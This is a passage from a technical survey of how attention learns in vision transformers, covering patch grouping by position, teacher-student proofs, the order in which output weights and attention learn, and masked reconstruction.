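A position in the signal group then outputs 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40, while a position elsewhere outputs 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The slope of the cube is 3 × 0.40² = 0.48 at the signal position and 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 at the other. Each logit changes by the attention weight times the gap between the patch's usefulness and the average, and usefulness is proportional to this slope. The logit from one signal position to another therefore changes by 0.05 × 0.48 × (1 − 0.40) = +0.0144. A logit between two positions within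 any other group changes by 0.05 × 0.12 × (0 − 0.20) = −0.0012. Since a group carries the signal in a quarter of the images, the average change in $\gamma$ is +0.0027. The table compares this with two variants of the model.

| Model | Change in within-group logit $\gamma$ | Change in between-group logit $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, extra weight on itself | +0.0027 | −0.0018 |
| Cube, uniform attention | 0 | 0 |
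| No cube, extra weight on itself | 0 | 0 |

At this step, attention learns nothing unless the model has both the extra weight each position places on itself and the cube. The extra weight makes a position's output depend on whether its own group carries the signal. The cube turns that difference in output into a difference in slope, so updates from signal positions count for more. If either is missing, the gains and losses cancel exactly when averaged over images.

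Jelassi and colleagues justify the extra weight on each position itself by treating the attention matrix as a table of dot products between position vectors. A random vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, which is much larger than its typical dot product with another random vector. But a standard transformer multiplies position vectors by separate query and key matrices, so its positions do not automatically start with extra weight on themselves.

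### The value vector and attention take turns

For the full data model, Jelassi and colleagues prove that the update of $\gamma$ is larger than that of $\rho$ at every step, so the ranking that defines patch association is correct from early on. The network becomes accurate only after three later events.

First, the value vector grows while attention hardly changes. The value vector's gradient scales as $\alpha^{m-1}$ and the logits' gradient as $\alpha^m$, so a small $\alpha$ slows attention more. The strays don't disturb this growth, because their random signs cancel in the average gradient as long as the model's predictions are too weak to affect the loss much. At the end of the event, the network scores individual patches well but still behaves like a generalised linear model, so it misclassifies many images.

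Next, the attention pattern changes. A stronger value vector can't fix the remaining errors because it amplifies both the strays and the signal. The larger $\alpha$ also makes the logits change faster, and the gap between $\gamma$ and $\rho$ widens. During this stage, $\alpha$ may stall or dip slightly. The stage ends when the signal group contributes more to the value gradient than the strays can.

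The value vector then grows again. Because the positions are now grouped, a larger $\alpha$ increases the margin between the two labels. During this event the population loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps, and the model learns to classify almost all images correctly.

A second theorem extends the result to training on a finite sample, with the value vector and logits starting at small random values. If the number of images is a large enough polynomial in the patch dimension, the trained logits stay very close to those learned from the population loss, so the groups emerge there too.

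The proof applies in the limit of very many patches, so it doesn't numerically describe a network with 196. It assumes that the total weight a position gives to the rest of its group stays between about $C/P$ and $P^{0.01}/P$. Even with groups of 4, and ignoring constant factors, the upper limit exceeds the lower one only if $P$ is above $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$. These limits also imply that most of a position's attention still goes to other groups at the end of training. The output is accurate because the contributions from patches outside the signal group largely cancel, while the small extra weight on the signal group adds up. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence comes from a simulation of the same model, where the large entries of the learned attention matrix coincided with the true groups.

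### Reusing the groups on a new task

A network that has learned the groups can reuse them for another classification task that has the same groups but a different feature. Jelassi and colleagues freeze the trained attention and retrain only the value vector. They prove that the number of images this requires grows only as a power of the logarithm of $P$, whereas an algorithm that isn't given the groups needs a number that grows as a power of $P$.

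A single normalised gradient step is enough to find a useful direction for the new feature. The frozen attention matrix gives every patch nearly the same total attention, so the first gradient for the value vector is close to a label-weighted sum of all patches. The strays and noise in this sum average out over images.

It is hard to tell signal from strays without knowing the groups. When there are far fewer training images than groups, most groups never carry the signal during training. If one of these groups carries it in a test image, its $C$ matching patches look like a few more strays, because nothing in the training data indicates that their positions belong together.

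The advantage comes from knowing the partition, so the cyclic network from the earlier counterexample should transfer equally well. The advantage also depends on the new task using the same groups. A network pretrained on photographs, for example, would have this advantage in classifying medical scans only if the two kinds of image had a similar layout. A fixed grouping of positions can't describe images whose layout varies, a case that the theory of masked reconstruction covers.

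### Position groups in trained vision transformers

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether real vision transformers learn groups of patches that aren't neighbours by shuffling the images of CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in 100 classes. They cut each image into square cells and rearranged the cells in the same way for every image. Then they trained a seven-layer vision transformer with 2 × 2 pixel patches, along with two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, which combine nearby pixels by design.

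With small cells, the convolutional networks lost much of their accuracy, while the transformer did equally well on shuffled and original images. Its position vectors also adapted to the shuffle, so the positions with the most similar vectors were scattered across the shuffled grid but were neighbours in the original image.

The transformer's stable accuracy follows from the design, so it isn't evidence for the theory. Shuffling whole patches only renumbers the positions, and the trainable position vectors start without any order. The recovered neighbourhoods are more informative because nothing built into the network specified which cells were adjacent, which means gradient descent found the spatial structure from the statistics of the images and labels. However, the comparison used dot products between position vectors, which equal the logits in the simplified model but not in a seven-layer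 network with separate query and key matrices.

Jelassi and colleagues found that position-only attention came close to the accuracy of ordinary attention on the smaller datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), as it did on ImageNet. These results don't show that the networks relied on groups of patches like those in the theorem, because they might have reached the same accuracy by using position in other ways.

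More recent measurements suggest that trained networks depend on both position and content. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares networks with trainable, sinusoidal and rotary position encodings to networks with none. With every type of encoding, the spatial structure of the patch representations stays partly tied to the position indices when the patches are shuffled. Without encodings, the structure comes from the visual content. A theory in which attention depends only on position can explain the structure that stays tied to position, but not the structure that moves with the content.

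### Good predictions without the right groups

Training doesn't always recover the groups, even when the labels depend on them. In another experiment, Jelassi and colleagues filled every patch with independent Gaussian noise and computed the label with a small convolutional network that applied the same cubic function to each group of positions. A one-layer vision transformer learned to predict the labels with low test error, but the similarities between its position vectors looked random and did not match the groups.

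Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the data. In their main model, patches in the signal group share a feature, so the images themselves contain evidence of the grouping. Independent Gaussian patches have no such regularity, and the groups appear only in the labelling rule. The researchers leave open which distributions lead a transformer to recover the groups.

### Learning the groups from a convolutional teacher

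Gaussian patches don't rule out recovery if the supervision is richer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, train a one-layer transformer to imitate another model, the teacher, on independent Gaussian patches. One such teacher is a convolution layer with average pooling. It scores every patch with the same set of $M$ filters, averages the scores over a group of $C$ positions and applies an activation function $\sigma$. With $V^*$ for the matrix of filters and $g(p)$ for the group of position $p$, the teacher's output at $p$ is

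$$f^*(X)_p = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{q\in g(p)} V^* X_q\Big)$$

The student replaces $V^*$ with a trainable value matrix and the fixed average with position-only attention, so it has to learn both the filters and the pooling groups. It uses the same filters at every position by design, because a transformer applies one value matrix to all patches.

The class of teachers also includes graph convolutions, where each node averages itself and its neighbours, so the groups may overlap. Another teacher always averages the same few positions. A linear predictor that uses a single position is the regression counterpart of group-sparse classification.

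The student starts with all weights at zero and trains on the population squared error between its outputs and the teacher's, to which the researchers add random noise. Again, symmetry reduces training to three scalars: the strength $c$ of the learned filters relative to $V^*$, and the logits inside and outside the group. When $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged, the excess loss (the part beyond the unavoidable noise) is proportional to

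$$\frac{(1-cs)^2}{C} + \frac{c^2(1-s)^2}{P-C}$$

where $s$ is the share of attention that a position gives to its group. The first term is the error in the group's contribution, and the second is the error from attention to positions outside it.

One of Zhang and colleagues' simulations uses 36 patches in groups of 4. At the start, $c = 0$ and attention is uniform, so $s = 1/9$ and the expression equals 0.25. Learning the correct filters without changing attention would lower it only to 0.222. The student can remove the remaining error only by learning the groups.

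With a teacher, attention can learn the groups without a cubic activation or extra weight from each position to itself, because the teacher provides a separate target for every position. Once the filters have begun to grow, attending to a position in the right group reduces the error at that position's output, and attending elsewhere increases it. The classification model has only one label for all positions. This difference suggests that detailed supervision can compensate for patches without shared features, although the two experiments with Gaussian patches also differ in their losses and activations.

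### How fast the student learns

Zhang and colleagues prove that the attention weights converge to the teacher's, so that each position ends up giving $1/C$ to every member of its group and nothing to the rest. This is a stronger outcome than patch association, which concerns only the ranking. The value matrix converges to $V^*$. After enough steps, the excess loss at step $T$ lies between two constant multiples of

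$$\frac{C\,P^4}{\eta\, T}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because the bounds match, the loss really does fall in proportion to $1/T$, and a finer analysis of the same setting couldn't yield a faster rate.

The softmax causes this slow decline. It gives zero weight to positions outside the group only if the gap between their logit and the logit for positions inside is infinite, and this gap grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of steps $T$. The weight outside the group therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The excess loss depends on the square of this weight, so it shrinks faster, as $1/T$.

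The number of patches matters much more. The theorem also requires a learning rate of at most order $M^{-1}P^{-5/2}$. At this limit, doubling the number of patches multiplies the steps needed for a given excess loss by $2^{6.5}$, or about 90. Part of this increase comes from adding up the errors of all positions, and part from dividing the logits by $\sqrt{P}$, so the trainable matrix must grow larger before attention becomes sharp.

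Compared with the earlier theorem, the new result allows more general teachers and activations but needs far more supervision.

| | Jelassi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | One feature with structured signs, plus noise | Independent Gaussian vectors |
| Supervision | One label per image | $M$ numbers per position |
| Activation | Odd power plus a small linear term | None, ReLU or leaky ReLU |
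| Learned content weights | One value vector | A full value matrix |
| Start of training | Small values, with extra attention to itself | All weights at zero |
| Training data in the theorems | Unlimited or a finite sample | Unlimited |
| Final attention | Own group ranks highest | Uniform over own group, zero elsewhere |

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, while leaky ReLU only shrinks them. Both theories still assume a single layer, a merged query-key matrix, attention that depends only on position, and groups of patch positions that are the same in every image.

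Zhang and colleagues support the position-only assumption with an experiment where attention could also use content. Training changed almost only the student's position-position block and the part of its value matrix that acts on patch content. This is reasonable evidence for the assumption with these teachers, which pool by position alone, but it doesn't imply that a network trained on photographs would leave the content blocks unused.

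Once the student has copied the teacher, the two perform similarly on other data. For any distribution of patches and targets with finite variance, the student's loss exceeds the teacher's by at most $\epsilon$ after a number of training steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The student may still perform badly on the new data if the teacher does. In simulations with exponentially distributed patches, the excess loss fell at about the predicted rate.

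On real images, attention can fail to group some positions correctly, a problem that does not appear with Gaussian patches. Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST handwritten digits and used its first layer as the teacher. The layer had 16 filters and pooled 81 patches in groups of nine. The student's value matrix reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the teacher's filters, and most of the student's attention weights matched the pooling groups. The exceptions were 18 positions near the border of the image, where the patches are almost always blank. A blank patch adds nothing to the average, whichever group it belongs to, so the loss gives gradient descent almost no information about how to group these positions.

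## How does attention find the patches that determine the label, and why does the output layer often learn first?

A classifier's attention weights affect the loss only through the output weights, which turn the attended patches into a prediction. Until the output weights separate the labels, moving attention from one patch to another doesn't systematically change the prediction. The output layer therefore often starts learning first, although the order depends on the starting weights and on how fast each layer learns.

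### The attention gradient contains the output weights

Take an attention layer that makes one prediction per image. A value vector $w$ scores each patch, and the prediction is the attention-weighted average of the scores:

$$F = \sum_q a_q\,\langle w, X_q\rangle$$

The formula for the update of one logit then becomes

$$g_q = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial F}\; a_q\,\big(\langle w, X_q\rangle - F\big)$$

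If $w = 0$, every $g_q$ is zero and attention stays as it is, as in the language model of Im and colleagues. The value vector moves anyway, because its own gradient contains the average patch instead of $w$:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial F}\,\sum_q a_q X_q$$

Suppose that 2 of 16 patches contain a feature of strength 1 that indicates the correct label, and the others contribute nothing on average. With cross-entropy loss, uniform attention and a learning rate of 1, the first step gives the value vector a strength of 0.5 × 2/16 = 0.0625 along that feature. A second step, on the attention logits, raises the relevant patches' logits by only 0.0017. If the value vector had started at strength 1, they would have risen about fifteen times as much.

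Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) described this order for translation models in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. Under uniform attention, such a model first learns which input words tend to occur with which output words, and these associations then drive attention to the right input word. To test whether attention depends on this first step, they built training data that made the word pairs hard to learn under uniform attention. Attention then failed to learn, and the model couldn't even copy its input.

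The reverse intervention helps a great deal. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), each output bit depends on a few input bits. With 512 input bits, a small transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned almost immediately when the researchers biased its attention towards the correct bits. Attention can determine when the loss drops, even where the output layer starts learning first.

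### How far attention lags behind

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reduce this mutual dependence to two variables. Their model receives $P$ random tokens of dimension $d$ and has to predict a linear function of the last one. Let $m$ be the alignment of the output weights with the correct function, and $\Delta$ the logit of the relevant token minus that of any other. Both start at zero, and while they are small,

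$$\dot m = \frac{1+\Delta}{\tau}, \qquad \dot\Delta = \frac{m}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = P\sqrt d$$

The solution is $m = \sinh(t/\tau)$ and $\Delta = \cosh(t/\tau) - 1$. At $t = 0.1\,\tau$, $m$ is 0.1 and $\Delta$ is 0.005. By $t = \tau$ they are 1.18 and 0.54, so the attention variable $\Delta$ has grown from about 5% of $m$ to about 46%. Each variable now speeds up the other, and the loss falls abruptly after a long plateau.

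Up to a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau is proportional to $P\sqrt d$. If the relevant token appears $B$ times, the plateau is $B$ times shorter, so its length is inversely proportional to the fraction of tokens that are relevant. Zucchet and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with standard attention and the Adam optimiser. The loss again fell abruptly after a plateau, as the small model predicts, but the plateau's length grew as $P^{0.80}d^{1.29}$ rather than $P\sqrt d$.

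### A property that the relevant patches share

Attention can fail to find the relevant patches even when the output weights are informative. Suppose one attention vector scores the patches of every image, and the relevant patches contain $+v$ in one class and $-v$ in the other. The two classes then push the attention vector in opposite directions, and the updates cancel. To find the relevant patches, attention needs a property they share regardless of the label.

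Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, give relevant patches two features, one common to both classes and one whose sign depends on the class. In their example of photographs of two types of bird, attention can use whatever marks a patch as "bird" instead of background, and the output weights can use whatever separates the two types. They prove that the first few gradient steps learn both features.

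Position can also be the shared property. Zhang, Meng and Cao (2025), in *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification*, study images of $P$ patches, each consisting of $d$ independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $\sigma$. A single patch determines the label:

$$y = \mathrm{sign}\,\langle v^*, X_{j^*}\rangle$$

The position $j^*$ is the same in every image, but it is not given to the network. The task is "group-sparse" because the image's $dP$ values form $P$ groups and only one group determines the label. A linear classifier with a separate weight for every value could represent the same rule, so attention can help only by reducing the number of examples needed to learn it.

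### Three steps to the relevant position

Zhang, Meng and Cao's network appends a position vector to each patch instead of adding it. The attention matrix and the value vector start at zero and train together on the population cross-entropy loss, at the same learning rate. When the number of patches is very large, the attention pattern settles in three steps.

1. The value vector moves to $\eta\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ times $v^*$. Attention does not change.
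2. The position-position correlation between every position and $j^*$ rises. At the same step, the value vector overshoots and reverses its direction. Uniform attention had included the random scores of all the irrelevant patches, which led to many confident mistakes.
3. Almost all attention is now on $j^*$, so the irrelevant patches no longer cause mistakes. The value vector turns back towards $v^*$ and keeps growing.

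The attention update in step 2 has the right sign because it uses the value vector from before the reversal. From then on, in all but a tiny fraction of images, every position gives $j^*$ a weight that differs from 1 by an amount exponentially small in $P$. The two mixed blocks of the attention matrix, which relate content to position, stay exactly zero throughout. Position vectors affect the attention weights but don't enter the prediction.

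The upper and lower bounds on the final loss differ only by a constant factor. The remaining loss comes from images whose relevant patch lies close to the boundary between the two labels. If the value vector has strength $\alpha$, the loss is proportional to $1/\alpha$ and its gradient to $1/\alpha^2$, so $\alpha$ grows as the cube root of the number of steps. Late in training, halving the loss therefore takes about eight times as many steps.

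Attention concentrates so quickly because the position vectors are long. Their squared length is $(P+1)/2$, and a position-position logit contains this factor twice, so with 196 patches the logit is about 9,700 times as large as it would be with position vectors of length 1. Using a single learning rate therefore gives attention a large advantage that is easy to miss.

Even this advantage is too small to focus attention on the relevant patch in an image of ordinary size. With 196 patches, a learning rate of 1 and the largest $\sigma$ that the theorem allows (1/3), the formulas give a logit gap of about 0.9 after step 2, which raises the relevant patch's attention weight only from 0.5% to 1.2%. The value vector still reverses, and since the attention gradient is proportional to it, the next step would move attention away from the relevant patch. The three-step sequence therefore requires very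 many patches. In simulations with four and six patches and a learning rate of 0.5, the network did learn to attend mainly to the correct position after 400 steps.

The trained attention also helps on a new task where the label depends on the same patch position. Zhang, Meng and Cao reset the value vector to zero, keep the attention matrix as a starting point and fine-tune both on $n$ new images, using each image once. If a clear margin separates the classes, the average error rate over this run is at most of order $(d+P)/n$, up to logarithmic factors. A linear classifier on the whole image needs a number of examples proportional to $dP$. For $P=196$ patches of $d=768$ values each, $d+P$ is 964 and $dP$ is 150,528. Much of this saving arises because pretraining has already identified the relevant patch.

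### Relevant patterns that can appear anywhere

A bird or a lesion can appear anywhere in an image, so position often doesn't indicate which patches are relevant. The earlier theory of Li and colleagues relies only on feature-feature correlations. In that theory, a majority vote between two decisive patterns determines the label. Patches with the majority pattern are label-relevant, patches with the other decisive pattern are confusing, and the rest are irrelevant to the label.

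Their bound on the number of training images grows roughly as

$$N \gtrsim \frac{1}{\big(r - c\,(\sigma_0+\tau)\big)^2}$$

where $r$ is the average fraction of label-relevant patches, $\sigma_0$ the error in the initial value matrix, $\tau$ the noise in the patches and $c$ a constant. Noise and initial error act like a loss of relevant patches. If $c = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, raising $\sigma_0 + \tau$ from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the requirement by 2.25. The number of training steps is proportional to $1/r$, the same dependence that Zucchet and colleagues find for their plateau. Relevant patches must also clearly outnumber confusing ones, by a factor that increases with the noise and the initial errors.

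If the attention weights stay at their initial values, the bound on the number of training images grows as $1/r^4$ instead of $1/r^2$ when noise and initial error are negligible. Halving the relevant fraction $r$ then multiplies the bound by sixteen instead of four. Both bounds give a sufficient number of images, so they don't prove that trained attention needs fewer. Li and colleagues measured the number needed on synthetic data, and it grew almost exactly as each bound predicts.

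Attention becomes sparse because training lengthens the query and key vectors of label-relevant patterns and leaves those of other patterns almost unchanged. The other patterns occur with both labels, so the updates don't push their vectors in a consistent direction. As the logits of the label-relevant patterns grow, the softmax makes the ratio of their attention weights to the others' grow exponentially with the difference in logits. Li and colleagues prove that the total weight on label-relevant patches approaches a value very close to 1, with a gap that shrinks roughly as one over the number of steps.

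A theorem in *CODI* (2026), a paper on self-supervised vision transformers, gives a simple condition for this concentration. Suppose every patch in a certain set is more useful than the attention-weighted average by at least $\gamma$, and no patch outside it is better than average. If the logits follow their own gradient, the set's total share of attention $\Pi$ grows at a rate of at least

$$(1-\Pi)\,\gamma \sum_{q\in\text{set}} a_q^2$$

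With 20 useful patches out of 196, this minimum rate is 0.0005$\gamma$ under uniform attention and 0.006$\gamma$ once those patches share half the attention equally. Attention therefore concentrates slowly at first, then faster. But the output weights determine which patches are useful, so the condition can fail completely while those weights are still uninformative.

In a simulation by Li and colleagues with 50 patches, half of them relevant and 5% confusing, the relevant patches' share of attention rose to nearly 1. *Radiomics-Guided Vision Transformers for Survival Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result on the same kind of data, using a loss that measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. This suggests that attention's concentration on relevant patches doesn't depend on one particular loss.

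To test the prediction on images, Li and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 pictures on plant backgrounds and trained a five-block vision transformer. Accuracy rose as they removed more of the background patches, even in a task where the background was misleading because 90% of the training birds but only 10% of the aeroplanes had plants behind them. These experiments support the predicted role of the fraction of relevant patches, but they don't show how attention finds those patches, because the researchers already knew where the background was.

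### Does training need a favourable start?

Zhang, Meng and Cao criticise several earlier theories, including that of Li and colleagues, for relying on impractical initial weights, special data patterns or parameters that stay fixed during training. The objection to the initial weights has some force. Li and colleagues assume that the initial model maps the patterns close to orthogonal directions, and that the query and key directions match for the two decisive patterns. With no initial error, a patch showing a decisive pattern starts with a logit of 1 for others of its kind and 0 for the rest, so before training it already gives each patch of its own kind about 2.7 times as much weight as any other patch.

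This assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Li and colleagues started from pretrained networks, and the better pretrained network gave higher accuracy on the bird and aeroplane task.

Zhang, Meng and Cao prove their result without a favourable start. All weights begin at zero, so the model initially prefers no patch, and all are trained. Other assumptions make the problem easier: the relevant patch is always in the same position, no patch is a confusing copy of the other class, and the training data are unlimited. The proof shows that attention can learn a fixed relevant position from zero weights. It leaves open whether attention can find a pattern whose position varies, among confusing patches, without help from the initial weights.

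### Correct labels before attention changes

Real networks start from random weights rather than from zero. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the output layer can also learn first from a random start, for sequences of words instead of images. The label is positive if two target words both occur. Every sequence also contains one common word, and the other words are random. Separate query, key and value matrices train together with a linear layer after them, and only the signs of the final output weights stay fixed.

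In the first phase, the linear layer learns to score the words while attention stays close to its initial, nearly uniform state. It needs only three scores, for example 2 for each target word and −3 for the common word. The common word acts as a threshold, so a sequence with both targets gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, one with a single target gets −1, and one with neither gets −3. The layer now classifies every training sequence correctly, but the loss is still large because the predictions are weak.

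In the second phase, the attention logits between the two target words rise, and those from a target word to the common word fall. Attention and the linear layer change together, and the training and test losses fall close to zero. In this task, the model predicts the correct labels before attention makes those predictions more confident, so accuracy alone can't be used to tell when attention learns.

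The proof requires wide matrices and small initial weights, whose scale depends on the width and sequence length. Under these conditions, the attention gradients are much smaller than the linear layer's but not exactly zero, whereas they are exactly zero when every weight starts at zero.

### Output, attention, output

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) analyses a task for which uniform attention is not enough. The network must detect whether a string contains a particular symbol $s$ from an alphabet of $d$ symbols. String length is unbounded and averages $d-1$ symbols. If $s$ occurs once in a string of 50 symbols, it gets only 2% of the weight in a uniform average. The model has one attention logit and one output weight per symbol, and no position vectors.

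A single gradient step on attention, followed by complete training of the output weights, provably cannot learn the task reliably. For any initial output weights and any step size, the error stays above a fixed constant for at least one target symbol. The formula for one logit suggests that this happens because an output weight chosen without knowledge of the target may be below average for the target symbol, in which case the attention step can reduce attention to that symbol. Training only one of the two layers also fails for some target.

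Training in three phases, starting from zero weights, succeeds for every target. First, one step on the output weights raises the target's score above the others. Next, one step on attention concentrates it on the target. Further steps on the output weights then reduce the remaining error. The theorem requires a very large attention step. With 50 symbols, a permitted error of 0.01 and a first output step of size 20, an attention step size of about 25,000 is sufficient. This schedule isolates what each layer contributes, but it is not a realistic way to train a network.

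Han and Ghoshdastidar compared the schedules on six tasks, using random initial weights and averaging over 50 runs. The table gives test accuracy for five tasks and test loss for the regression task.

| Training schedule | Contains one symbol | Contains either of two | Contains both of two | First and last symbols match | Next symbol from earlier pairs | Regression on one token (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
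| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Attention, output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output, attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Updating attention too early can reduce accuracy. For recognising one symbol, accuracy was 0.86 when attention stayed at its random initial values, but 0.76 when attention took one uninformed step before the output training.

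When both layers trained together, the output weights separated first in all six tasks. In the task of matching first and last symbols, this lead was very short, but attention finished learning before the output weights did. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) also built a two-layer language model's attention circuit in sequence, with a gradient step first on an output matrix and then on the attention key matrices.

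The exception is the task that requires both of two symbols, where training attention alone does about as well as the three-phase schedule. In this task, the model has four heads and each attention phase lasts several steps. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that when several heads have random output weights, some favour a target symbol by chance, so their attention has a useful gradient from the start. If this is right, the order of training should matter less in vision transformers, which usually have several heads per layer.

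### From symbols back to patches

The results of Yang and colleagues and of Han and Ghoshdastidar apply only partly to image patches. The attention gradient still depends on the output weights, because that dependence follows from the softmax for any kind of token. Recognising a symbol also resembles deciding whether some patch shows a given feature. But occurrences of the same symbol are identical, whereas patches of fur differ in colour, lighting and noise. The proofs of failure also use variable-length strings, while an image has a fixed number of patches, so they don't establish that an attention-first schedule would fail on images.

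The model of Barnfield and colleagues is closer to real images: only positive images contain a weak signal among the noise. The output weights again learn first. The first gradient step partly aligns them with the signal but leaves the attention vector at zero. The second step aligns attention, and the researchers then train the output weights fully on fresh data. As the number of patches $P$ grows, the best attention classifier becomes perfect if the signal strength stays above $\sqrt{2\ln P}$ by a constant factor, whereas a linear classifier needs a strength that grows faster than $\sqrt P$. For 196 patches, $\sqrt{2\ln P}$ is about 3.2 and $\sqrt P$ is 14.

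The second step can also turn attention away from the signal. Attending to high-scoring patches raises the prediction, which reduces the loss on a positive image but increases it on a negative one, where those patches are noise. Suppose 20% of images are positive, with one signal patch of strength 1 among ten. If the loss is equally sensitive to the predictions for both classes, the updates from negative images outweigh those from positive ones by 7.2 to 2.0, and the attention vector points away from the signal.

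Barnfield and colleagues show that the learning rate of the bias, a constant added to the prediction, can prevent this. If positive images are rare, a large first step on the bias makes the model predict "negative" by default. Negative images then produce little loss, so the positive ones determine where attention goes. Attention therefore depends on what the output layer has already learned, as well as on whether the output layer learns first.

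### When attention can lead

In the two-variable model of Zucchet and colleagues, which part learns first depends on the learning rates and the initial output weights. When both variables start from zero and have equal learning rates, $\Delta$ stays below $m$ for as long as the approximation holds. If attention's learning rate is 100 times the output's, the output still moves first, but $\Delta$ overtakes $m$ when both are only 0.02. If the output weights start with an alignment above 1, attention moves faster from the first step even at equal rates.

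A theory can make the output layer learn first through its choice of learning rates or initial weights. Tian and colleagues assume an output layer that learns much faster than attention. Jelassi and colleagues start with a small value vector that already points along the correct feature, so attention has a weak but correct gradient from the beginning but still lags behind the output layer.

If the output weights are fixed, there is no learning order to explain, and attention can learn immediately provided that those weights suit the task. A pretrained output layer may suit it, but Han and Ghoshdastidar show that when only attention is trained, no single set of output weights works for every target symbol with one head. Training the output weights while attention stays fixed can also work if there are enough heads. In their task, one head per symbol is enough, but a number of heads proportional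 to $\sqrt d$ with a small constant is not, at least when the output weights have limited size.

When there are few training images, the output weights may fit the noise patches of individual images early in training instead of the feature that determines the label. Attention then shifts toward patches whose scores are useful only on the training set.

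## How does attention develop when the model learns to fill in masked patches?

Masked reconstruction trains a network without labels by hiding random patches of each image and having the network predict them from the visible ones. The standard version for images is the masked autoencoder, which typically hides 75% of the patches. Its encoder processes only the visible patches. Its decoder then predicts the missing pixels from the encoder's output and a placeholder for each hidden patch.

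### What masking changes

Without masking, a network can reconstruct each patch from the patch itself. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (Yue, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared vision transformers trained to reconstruct ImageNet images with and without masking. A linear classifier on the frozen features reached 55.4% accuracy with masking and 5.7% without. After fine-tuning the whole network, accuracy was 82.9% with masking and 78.7% without. A network with no pretraining reached 78.6%, so reconstruction without masking had taught the network almost nothing useful for classification.

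Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, explain the difference for a linear network with a single hidden unit and no attention. Let $r$ be the direction of its weights, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the data and $\rho$ the fraction of coordinates that masking hides. While the weights are small, the loss favours directions with a high value of

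$$r^\top \Sigma\, r \;\;\text{(no masking)}, \qquad \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top\big(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma\big)\, r \;\;\text{(masking)}$$

Masking removes the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each coordinate, because a hidden coordinate can't help predict itself. Suppose coordinates 1 and 2 each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, while coordinate 3 is independent noise with a variance of 10. Without masking, coordinate 3 scores 10 and the direction shared by coordinates 1 and 2 scores 3. With half the coordinates hidden, those scores fall to 0 and 0.25, respectively.

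Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that when noise is stronger in some coordinates than in others, masked reconstruction can recover a shared feature from a number of examples proportional to the dimension. Under further conditions on the noise, PCA fails at every fixed ratio of examples to dimensions. Maulen-Soto and Boyer's attention layer, trained to reconstruct unmasked inputs, learns the first principal component and so has the same weakness.

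The proof assumes that training averages over all possible masks. In practice, drawing a new mask each time an image appears approximates this average. When Medina Moreira and colleagues trained a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes without random crops or flips, new masks led to better classification than one fixed mask per image. A shifted crop makes the same mask hide different content, and adding crops and flips narrowed the difference, mainly by improving the results with fixed masks.

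### Images whose layout varies

Huang and colleagues derive how attention develops under masked reconstruction. Their images come from $K$ equally likely clusters, which we can think of as beaches, forests and so on. Each cluster divides the $P$ positions into areas in its own way. All patches in area $j$ of an image from cluster $k$ have the same content,

$$X_p = z_j\, v_{k,j}$$

where $v_{k,j}$ is the area's feature and $z_j$ is its strength in that image. The strength lies between two limits, $L$ and $U$. The features are orthogonal to each other, including across clusters, and the patches contain no noise. In each cluster, one area is global, with about $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches, and the others are local, with about $P^{\kappa_s}$ patches each. The exponent $\kappa_c$ is slightly above 0.5 or larger, and $\kappa_s$ is at most 0.5.

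Masking sets a random fraction $\gamma$ of the patches to zero. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the masked patches and averaged over all images and masks. Since the values are fixed, training can reduce this loss only by changing attention.

A masked patch has no content, so its query consists of its position vector alone. Its logit for another patch is

$$\ell_{pq} = \begin{cases} z_m\, e_p^\top Q\, v_{k,m} + e_p^\top Q\, e_q & \text{if } q \text{ is visible and lies in area } m\\ e_p^\top Q\, e_q & \text{if } q \text{ is masked}\end{cases}$$

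Real masked autoencoders use a trainable placeholder vector instead of zero. But every masked patch has the same placeholder, so only the position vector distinguishes one masked query from another.

The visible patches reveal which cluster an image belongs to, but position alone doesn't. Suppose position 3 lies in the sky area of beach images and in the leaf area of forest images. Training can give position 3 a high correlation with both beach sky and forest leaves. In a beach image, the correlation with leaves has no effect because no patch shows leaves.

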